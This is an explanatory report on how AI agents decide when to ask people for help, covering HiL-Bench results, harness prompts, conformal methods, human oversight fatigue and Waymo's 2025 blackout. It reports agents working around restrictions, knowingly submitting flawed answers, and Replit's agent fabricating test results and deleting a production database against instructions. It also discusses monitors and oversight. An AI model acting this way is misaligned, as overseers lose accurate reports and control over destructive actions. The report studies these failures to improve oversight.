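Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

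In the example, the Ask-F1 is 57%. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

Ask-F1 is less useful to a company than its two parts because it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the refund example, failing to ask could do far more harm than asking a needless question. Every task in the benchmark is also missing information, so an agent could score well and still ask questions when a task includes everything it needs.

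A language model, Llama 3.3, simulates the person who answers. It compares each question with a list of details missing from the task and returns the stored answer if one matches. In a test, it accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant. If a question asks about two missing details, the model provides at most one, whereas a helpful colleague would provide both.

### What the agents did instead of asking

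The table shows results in per cent for four models, from *HiL Bench*, the version of the paper on Scale's website. A task counts as solved if any of three tries succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
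| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks but solved only 39% of the tasks, because missing even one gap fails the task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four about 14% of the time, and does so at least once in three tries about 36% of the time. This assumes the gaps are independent, which is only roughly true. GPT-5.4 solved far more database tasks than the same calculation predicts, presumably because some tasks had gaps that were easier to notice.

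The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although tasks had almost four information gaps on average. They usually carried on with a wrong belief. When a user wanted mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it wrote in its notes that a column did not exist in the database but still used that column in a query.

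Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude asked roughly one question per missing piece of information, but in software tasks only a quarter of its questions were relevant.

Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report this in nine of 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, all from a version of the test in which it had no way to ask. When it could ask, it still did the same in eight of 20, so noticing a problem and acting on it seem to be separate skills.

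All four models solved fewer software tasks than database tasks when they had to ask for missing information. Elfeki and colleagues think this is because models know common engineering practice well and fall back on it, whereas they can more easily tell when they don't know a database's business terms. An agent is least likely to ask when new conditions resemble familiar ones, as with the 14-day return rule in Portugal, where customers' messages look no different.

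Agents also need to ask useful questions and understand the answers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed information from 285 long tasks and found that models differed most in the quality of their questions, how often they asked too much, and how often they misread the answer.

### Instructions that work in one harness

Elfeki and colleagues ran every model in the same research harness, but customers mostly use commercial ones. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues) tested several commercial harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks within three tries, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both harnesses have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. Some harnesses strongly discourage or even prevent questions once the agent has moved from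 planning to writing code, which is when most gaps in its information appear.

Trinh and colleagues then added detailed instructions on asking questions and a second tool for asking them. The best version raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code to only 15%.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. One version said that the agent must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. All of Codex's gain came from this version, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code asked only about one more question than before and solved 12% of tasks.

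The original instruction let the agent skip a question if it believed the answer was in the code. Under another version, an answer that was only implicit in the code was not enough reason to skip the question. Claude Code's success rate rose by about a fifth in relative terms with this change, while Codex gained nothing because it was already asking almost as much as it could. Trinh and colleagues also report that instructions that work very well in one harness can lower scores in another, but they give no figures for this.

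The stricter rule suits HiL-Bench unusually well because the benchmark is designed so that the answers are never in the code. In most companies, many answers are in the code, so an agent following this rule would ask colleagues about things it could have looked up in a few seconds. A company that tunes its instructions on HiL-Bench should also count how many questions the agent asks on tasks where no information is missing.

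### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it gained a further point if it had found all the gaps, or a proportional fraction if it had found only some.

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it asks. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. If q is the chance that a question does so, then

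expected reward for asking = 0.55q − 0.1(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, so the agent is rewarded on average for asking a question that has only a one in six chance of being useful. A company with busy staff would want a larger penalty. A penalty of 0.55 points would raise the threshold to 50%.

In database tasks, training raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. In software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Since the reward gave no points for solving a task, the rise in solved tasks supports the claim that poor asking had been holding the model back. However, each field had only 30 test tasks, so 7% is about two tasks.

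The skill also transferred between database and software tasks. A model trained on only one asked better questions in the other, though the gains were smaller than with training in the same field. This result is more encouraging than those from the experiments with four text environments, where reinforcement learning in one usually lowered scores in the others.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Both kinds of task had three to five gaps, the same asking tool and the same reward, so the model may have learned that such tasks always lack information and that asking is rewarded. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would help separate the two explanations. If it kept asking, it would have learned a habit that works on the benchmark but would annoy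 users.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and Claude Opus 5 scored 57%. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about five points. A leading agent may now do almost as well when it has to ask for missing information as the models of early 2026 did when they were given all of it.

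Part of the apparent rise may come from changes in the test. GPT-5.5 scores 40% in the ranking but 29% in the paper, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking but 24% in the paper. The ranking has no explanation for the difference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex score about the same in both. Within the ranking alone, the best score still doubled from about 40% for the spring 2026 models.

Scale has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so some developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. The ranking gives each model a single score and omits precision for the new models, so it is unclear whether they ask better questions or just more questions.

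General ability doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about asking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, below Opus 4.7's 42%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, below GPT-5.5's 40%, though the margins of error overlap. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* show that Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent has the information it needs. It scored only 57% on HiL-Bench, where it had to find out what the task required, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and harnesses differ.

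### How often Claude Code pauses at work

Data from real users seem to give a better picture of agents' willingness to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

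Yet Claude Code with its default settings solved only 3% of the HiL-Bench tasks in May. Both findings can be true because Anthropic counted the questions Claude asked, while HiL-Bench also counts the ones it should have asked. Suppose an agent lacks a necessary fact in 100 of 1,000 turns. It asks for the fact in 30 of those turns and pauses in another 90 turns for other reasons, while users interrupt it 70 times. The agent stops 120 times, more often than users interrupt it, but it does not ask about 70% of the missing facts.

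In Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude stopped, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 21% were to get test results or other diagnostic information. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, which is the closest match to what HiL-Bench tests. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions probably supplied facts that Claude should have asked for.

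Users can interrupt only when they notice something wrong, and they may not notice a plausible guess. A low interruption rate is therefore poor evidence that the agent asked enough. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. But an agent can almost never finish the HiL-Bench tasks by guessing, whereas real requests often allow a reasonable default, so the 3% figure greatly understates how useful Claude Code was.

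Rules can block an agent, just as missing information can. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that in most of the cases it had found of Claude running into restrictions during evaluations and internal use, Claude worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

### The person who has to answer

A question helps only if the person thinks about it. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, so a long task can produce many requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

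Fatigue changes when an agent should ask for help. In the refund example, an error costs €200, a colleague's time costs €6 and colleagues are wrong 2% of the time. An agent with an 8% chance of error should ask, because the colleague's help is worth (0.08 − 0.02) × €200, or €12. If a stream of requests makes colleagues careless and they are wrong 6% of the time, their help is worth only €4, less than the €6 it costs. Needless questions can therefore reduce the value of asking when help is needed. Fatigue also weakens error-rate guarantees that assume the person's answer is right. And an operator may have too few people to answer, as Waymo did during a blackout in 2025.

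Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, yet still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. With agents, the operator also has to follow a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and results. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

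In the long run, they argue, people who delegate their work lose the skills they need to check it, and beginners may never acquire them. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as success, as Cursor did with some of its users' reactions, approvals from inattentive people reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Future versions of the agent would produce more of these summaries, and people would check its work even less.

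Research on automation supports the general pattern, and inattention to repeated prompts is well documented, but the evidence of lasting skill loss from AI is newer and less direct. It includes programmers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study doesn't show that programmers become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

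Anthropic's data offer the best evidence that people who let a coding agent act without approval still supervise it. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, when they should have fallen if users had stopped supervising. Anthropic concludes that people learn to stop checking every step and to watch for moments when they need to intervene. On this view, someone who no longer reads each request may be using their attention well, and requiring approval of every action would add work without necessarily adding safety.

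The reply is a strong argument against the idea that people inevitably become passive, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors that matter. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, or because automatic approval leaves them no other way to object. Programmers can also test an agent's work more easily than lawyers or doctors can. Among Anthropic's business customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and both figures are upper limits. People therefore seem to supervise least closely on the most complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to foresee.

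The skills people are losing may not be the ones they need to supervise agents. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that knowing the subject made people more effective users, while proficiency in coding did not. Subject experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. An accountant who has forgotten how to write a database query could therefore still supervise an agent that writes one, if they still know what the figures should look like. But people gain much of that knowledge by doing the work themselves, so the finding reduces the concern about lost skills without removing it.

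Mitchell and colleagues do not want people to approve every step either. They suggest setting limits within which an agent can act alone, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it. For important decisions, the reviewer could write down a view before seeing the agent's. Staff could also rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI. These measures take time, and there is some evidence that people dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

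Good questions could also reduce the burden on the person. Someone who knows how fast a quick pit stop is can tell the agent more easily than they can check a 40-step plan for a mistake it missed. An agent that asks three precise questions and otherwise works within agreed limits would need less of the person's attention than one that requests approval 40 times, and it would get information it lacks.

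A company can measure whether its staff can still oversee an agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the agent's work and recording how many the reviewers catch. If the same reviewers caught fewer errors after six months of using the agent, while a group that did the work by hand showed no decline, that would be far better evidence of skill loss than the reviewers' own accounts. The company would have to keep the planted errors from reaching customers and tell staff that the results would not count against them, since the records could easily be used to monitor employees.

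## Help requests with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting the threshold at which an agent asks for help, can keep errors below a chosen rate. It works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, provided that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Better instructions and training can make an agent ask more often, but they don't give a company an estimate of how many errors will remain.

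Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that follow instructions in plain language. Their system, KnowNo, handles requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four actions, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model assigns a probability to each. KnowNo then decides whether to ask:

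1. In advance, people label the right action in a set of calibration examples, which are situations of the kind the robot will meet.
2. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. The software sorts the scores and picks one as the cut-off. With N examples and a target error rate of ε, this is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
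4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 examples and a 10% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.70. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 48% and the metal bowl 37%, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 92%, the robot would act without asking.

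The guarantee comes from ranking the new situation's score with the 99 old ones. If all 100 situations come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the right action passes the cut-off, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to a person, who picks it.

A weaker model can still reach the target success rate, but it has to ask for help more often. On kitchen tasks with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. With PaLM 2, a real robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing an action but not carrying it out. A simpler rule that reached the same planning success asked for help in 81% of trials.

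The target error rate is an average over all situations. If one instruction in ten involves an unusual object, a robot with a 10% target could fail on all of them and still meet the target. The true error rate also varies by chance with the examples used for calibration. With 99 examples, it typically falls between 7% and 13%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, which gave them 99% confidence of reaching their target. They also assumed that the person always answers correctly.

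*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in longer tasks, separate guarantees for each step don't add up to a guarantee for the whole task, because an agent's own actions change what it sees next. Ren and colleagues solved this by calibrating on whole sequences, giving each sequence the score of its worst step. On a food-sorting task, their robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, but it needed help at least once in 92% of all trials.

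### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Suppose the washing machine company calibrates its refund agent on Irish cases with a 10% target error rate, then deploys it in Portugal. The agent should now refuse the 30% of requests that arrive between day 15 and day 30, but it is 97% confident that it should grant them. Only that option passes the cut-off, so it pays without asking. If it still errs on 10% of the other requests, its total error rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, although it asks no more questions than it did in Ireland.

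A shift that lowers the model's confidence may do less harm. If an unfamiliar complaint about a heat pump spreads the model's confidence across several options, several or none will pass the cut-off, and the agent asks for help either way. The guarantee fails most badly when the agent is confident and wrong, which is also when a person's help would be most useful.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adjust the cut-off by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new domain. To measure this resemblance, they convert each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. This requires prompts from the new domain but not their correct answers. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, their method kept closer to its target than the standard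 method, especially when the shift was large.

The weighting corrects for unfamiliar inputs but not for a new rule, so the refund agent's error rate would stay at 37%. If the new prompts look like nothing in the calibration set, an exact correction would keep every option, and the agent would always ask for help. Lin and colleagues limit this effect with an adjustable setting, but too low a value can let errors exceed the target.

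A model's answers can also change while its inputs stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a model calibrated alone loses its guarantee if it later reads other agents' answers before giving its own. A company that adds a second agent to the refund desk would therefore have to recalibrate the first with both running.

### Predicting when a robot arm needs help

KnowNo requires a short list of options, but many newer robots run on models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Their mistakes often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) built a monitor for such a robot in a toy kitchen. The robot's model outputs each short movement as a series of tokens. INSIGHT computes four measures of uncertainty for every token, and a small neural network learns which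 patterns in these measures precede trouble. An expert provided the training labels by marking each step at which the robot's planned movement would not advance the task.

Karli and colleagues compared INSIGHT with a conformal monitor that reduces each step to a single measure of uncertainty. They calibrated this monitor to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, then tested both monitors on familiar scenes and on scenes with new objects and positions. The first two rows for each monitor come from their results, and the shares of steps are calculated from them.

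| | Familiar scenes (%) | Changed scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed help | 27 | 43 |
| INSIGHT: needed requests missed | 22 | 57 |
| INSIGHT: requests that were needless | 20 | 27 |
| INSIGHT: steps with a request | 27 | 25 |
| Conformal: needed requests missed | 18 | 25 |
| Conformal: requests that were needless | 68 | 55 |
| Conformal: steps with a request | 69 | 71 |

In familiar scenes, INSIGHT was clearly better than the conformal monitor because it raised far fewer false alarms and missed only slightly more requests. In changed scenes, the robot needed help much more often, but INSIGHT asked slightly less often than before and missed more than half of the steps where it should have asked. The conformal monitor missed 25% of them, mainly because it asked at about seven steps in ten. Asking at random that often would have missed 29%.

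Karli and colleagues got better results when they included changed scenes in both training and testing. The conformal monitor then missed 20% of needed requests, as intended, and INSIGHT missed 30%. Labels that record only whether each attempt succeeded take less work to collect, but they were less useful. A version of INSIGHT trained only on these labels missed 82% of needed requests in familiar scenes and 90% in changed ones.

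The expert-trained version also requested help earliest in a live test. In failed attempts, its first request came at step 5.6 on average, compared with 6.9 for a conformal monitor calibrated on the outcomes of whole attempts and 7.9 for the version of INSIGHT trained on those outcomes. Steps are counted from the start of the attempt, so they don't measure how long the robot had been in trouble before it requested help. The expert-trained version also interrupted successful attempts more often, with 0.7 requests per attempt, compared with 0.5 for the conformal monitor and 0.1 for the outcome-trained version.

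### Adjusting the threshold during work

An agent can adjust its threshold for asking for help as it works, instead of fixing it before deployment. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, aim to limit missed support, which they define as the share of cases where help would have improved the agent's work but the agent didn't ask. The help can come from a person, a database or another model.

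For each task, their software estimates the chance that help would improve the result. If this score reaches a threshold, the agent asks. If the score is below the threshold, it still asks with a small probability, such as 10%. Without these random requests, the software would never find out that it was missing useful help, because it sees the benefit of help only when the agent asks. Each time it does, someone or something has to judge whether the agent's work improved. If the work did improve, the threshold moves by

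change = η × [α − (1 − p)] ÷ p

Here α is the target for missed support, p is the chance that the agent would ask in such a case, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the help made no difference, the threshold does not change.

Suppose the target is 20%, η is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.50. When help improves a case above the threshold, p is 1 and the threshold rises by 0.002, so the agent will ask for help slightly less often. When a random request reveals that help was useful in a case below the threshold, p is 0.1 and the threshold falls by 0.07. The second adjustment is large because random requests reveal only about one in ten of these cases, so each one must also count for those that go unobserved.

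Kiyani and colleagues proved that, at any chosen confidence level, missed support stays below the target plus a margin. The margin shrinks as the agent sees more cases in which help is useful. The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, which is a large advantage over KnowNo's guarantee. It therefore holds under domain shift and even if the scores are useless, though an agent with useless scores will ask too often.

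However, the proven margin is wide. With a 10% rate of random requests, η at 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help was useful, and still 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, missed support approached the target much sooner than the proof guarantees. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so an agent could miss most of the help it needed in Portugal, ask too much in Ireland, and still have an acceptable overall rate. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the judgements about whether help was useful are wrong.

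The experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and mathematics. Datasets, tools or another model supplied the help, so the experiments did not test whether people would tire of answering. Three older models also decided for themselves when to ask, and most did so badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help on 65% of mathematics problems, though help would have turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 4%. It still failed to ask on 14% of the problems where help would have corrected its answer. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, failed to ask in 71% of the medical diagnosis cases where help would have been useful.

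Kiyani and colleagues set their target to each model's own rate of missed support, then compared how often the agents asked for help. In all 12 combinations of task and model, software that learned its scores from the wording of the tasks asked less often than the model did. A version that relied only on the model's stated confidence was inconsistent and sometimes asked more often. The rate of missed support did not improve. A hospital that found a 71% rate of missed support unacceptable would have to set a lower target and accept more questions.

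### Mistakes that can't be undone

A low average error rate isn't very reassuring if a single mistake can cause a catastrophe. The agent can't learn such a task by trial and error, because it may not get another try after its first error.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They measure its regret over T steps:

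regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe

They proved that there is a way of asking for which the worst-case expected regret and the share of steps with a question both approach zero as T grows. In the long run, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and hardly ever has to ask. The proof requires several conditions:

- The mentor is always available and follows a fixed policy.
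- Advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most L × D to the risk, for some constant L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn in a world without catastrophes.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. To improve these weights, it asks the mentor for help at random times. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights and asks for help only if the mentor hasn't recommended the action that policy chooses in a similar situation. The weights make mistakes rare, while checking against the mentor's past recommendations limits how bad each one can be.

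Plaut and colleagues also proved that the last condition can't simply be dropped. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks at a falling rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. There are more regions than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

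Even when the theorem applies, its guarantees can improve very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound on help requests takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. A real agent might do much better than these bounds, but they offer no practical assurance for an agent that reads long documents.

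The condition on similar situations can fail too. A robot one step from a staircase is in nearly the same position as a robot two steps away, but "move forward" is safe advice only for the second robot. The refund agent would have the same problem if its case descriptions left out the country. If the mentor is careless, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be about as safe as a careless person.

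A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their job well. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't distinguish them on its own, but a mentor can tell it which is which. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare, even if it can never start again. The number of steps required still grows exponentially with n.

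### When the expert gets tired

A real mentor's policy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Most systems that learn to defer cases to an expert treat the expert's accuracy as constant, so they keep sending cases after the expert has become tired.

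The paper's system gives a neural network the current case and the expert's most recent known result, and the network learns from past sessions how accuracy tends to change over time. The researchers tested it on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised the combined accuracy of the human and model from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest could be due to chance.

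Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy changes over time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's results reduced performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped in a way not seen in training, but even then it added no more than about 0.6 points. A company would therefore gain most from records of how its staff's accuracy changes over a shift.

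The system also did well on chest X-rays, but there the researchers exaggerated the expert's drift to make differences between methods easier to see. In all their experiments, the cases came from an unchanging source. This matters because the system gives more cases to the model when the expert tires, and if the cases have also shifted, the model may be even less reliable than the tired expert.

A system that rarely consults the expert can't notice when the expert has recovered. The paper suggests deferring to the expert occasionally to check, as Kiyani and colleagues do to find missed opportunities for help.

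### Taking over and handing back

A supervisor may need to take over for a while instead of answering one question at a time, because an agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which had already fabricated data and test results, deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe such clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

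current error rate = baseline rate + remaining effects of past errors

Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, but each error raises the error rate by two an hour, and this increase halves every ten minutes. Just after an isolated error, the rate is three errors an hour, and 20 minutes later it is 1.5. A supervisor might take over after the error and hand control back once the rate has fallen.

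Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones in recorded sessions from GitHub coding agents. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, then reported that a set-up step was missing although it had already seen the code for it. The researchers fitted a model that uses earlier errors on some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a model that used the project and the age of the session but not the earlier errors. The improvement was 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the record about 1.2 times as likely per error under the model with history. A second test, on 9,017 decisions by agents with conflicting goals, also favoured using history.

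This is modest evidence that errors cluster. It doesn't show that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work could produce several independent errors. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The error labels are provisional, and the researchers had tried other versions of the model before the final test.

They studied the takeover decision itself only in a simulation, where they assumed that human checking makes errors less likely to spread. A policy that learned when to switch between the AI and the human scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation began with the AI in charge, the human controlled 0.9% of the time if errors had half their normal tendency to trigger others, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost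 of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut the human's share from 76% to 14%.

A company would therefore need good estimates of both quantities before using such a policy. It would also need to detect errors quickly, because the simulated supervisor sees every error immediately. The policy sets only how likely a handover is at each moment, so the company would need a separate emergency stop for errors that can't wait.

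## Waymo's robotaxis: the 2025 blackout and the 2026 withdrawal from freeways

Rules for when to ask a person for help usually assume that the person will answer in time. That assumption failed for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many of its cars asked for help at once and blocked streets while they waited. In 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem, when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

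### What a car does when it is unsure

A Waymo car tracks nearby objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predicts how they will move, and plans a path. According to Waymo, the software that interprets the scene has two parts. A fast part combines the sensor data for moment-to-moment driving. A slower vision-language model applies a language model's general knowledge to camera images, which helps in rare scenes where knowing where objects are isn't enough. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, there may be room to drive past, but the model can signal that the car should take another route. The planning software considers this signal along with other inputs. Public accounts of the blackout and the freeway incidents don't mention the vision-language model, so its role in them is unknown.

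A car that still can't resolve a situation can contact remote assistance, a team of people who view the scene through its sensors and respond to its requests. They might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a way around an obstacle. They don't steer, and the car's software decides whether to act on their response. A slow connection therefore can't make a moving car swerve, but the car needs something safe to do while it waits.

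### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to the company's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. So many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

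Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over, and resumed on Sunday afternoon.

The city's board of supervisors held a hearing on the failure in March 2026. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune reported that Waymo's San Francisco fleet numbered in the hundreds. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

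Waymo apologised and told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its response to calls on the hotline that police and firefighters use. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for an answer. The backlog therefore delayed calls in which emergency crews could have told Waymo which cars to move first.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

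This is a fair account of why the cars stayed stuck, but Waymo had also designed them to ask for confirmation. Waymo says it added these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, but the policy no longer suited the larger fleet.

In the standard classification of automated driving, a level 4 system can bring itself to a safe state without human help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer, which a human driver would not do. More staff would shorten the pause, but the car would still be stopped in a traffic lane.

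### Why the requests arrive together

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each sends a help request once every two hours, and each answer takes one minute.

staff needed = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60 = 500 × 1 ÷ 60 = 8.3

About eight people would be busy at any moment. If the company has 12 on duty and requests arrive at random, the average wait before someone responds is about three seconds.

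If the cars request help independently, the hourly total will typically be within about 22 of the average of 500. Demand from a larger fleet varies even less relative to its average, so the company can plan for ordinary demand with a small margin. But a blackout puts every car in the same unfamiliar situation at once. If each car then requests help ten times as often, the company needs 83 people to answer 5,000 requests an hour.

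The table shows what happens if only 12 people are on duty, assuming that each car stays where it is until it gets an answer and that conditions last long enough for the numbers to settle.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Staff needed if all cars keep moving | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8.3 | 991 | 9 | About 1 minute |
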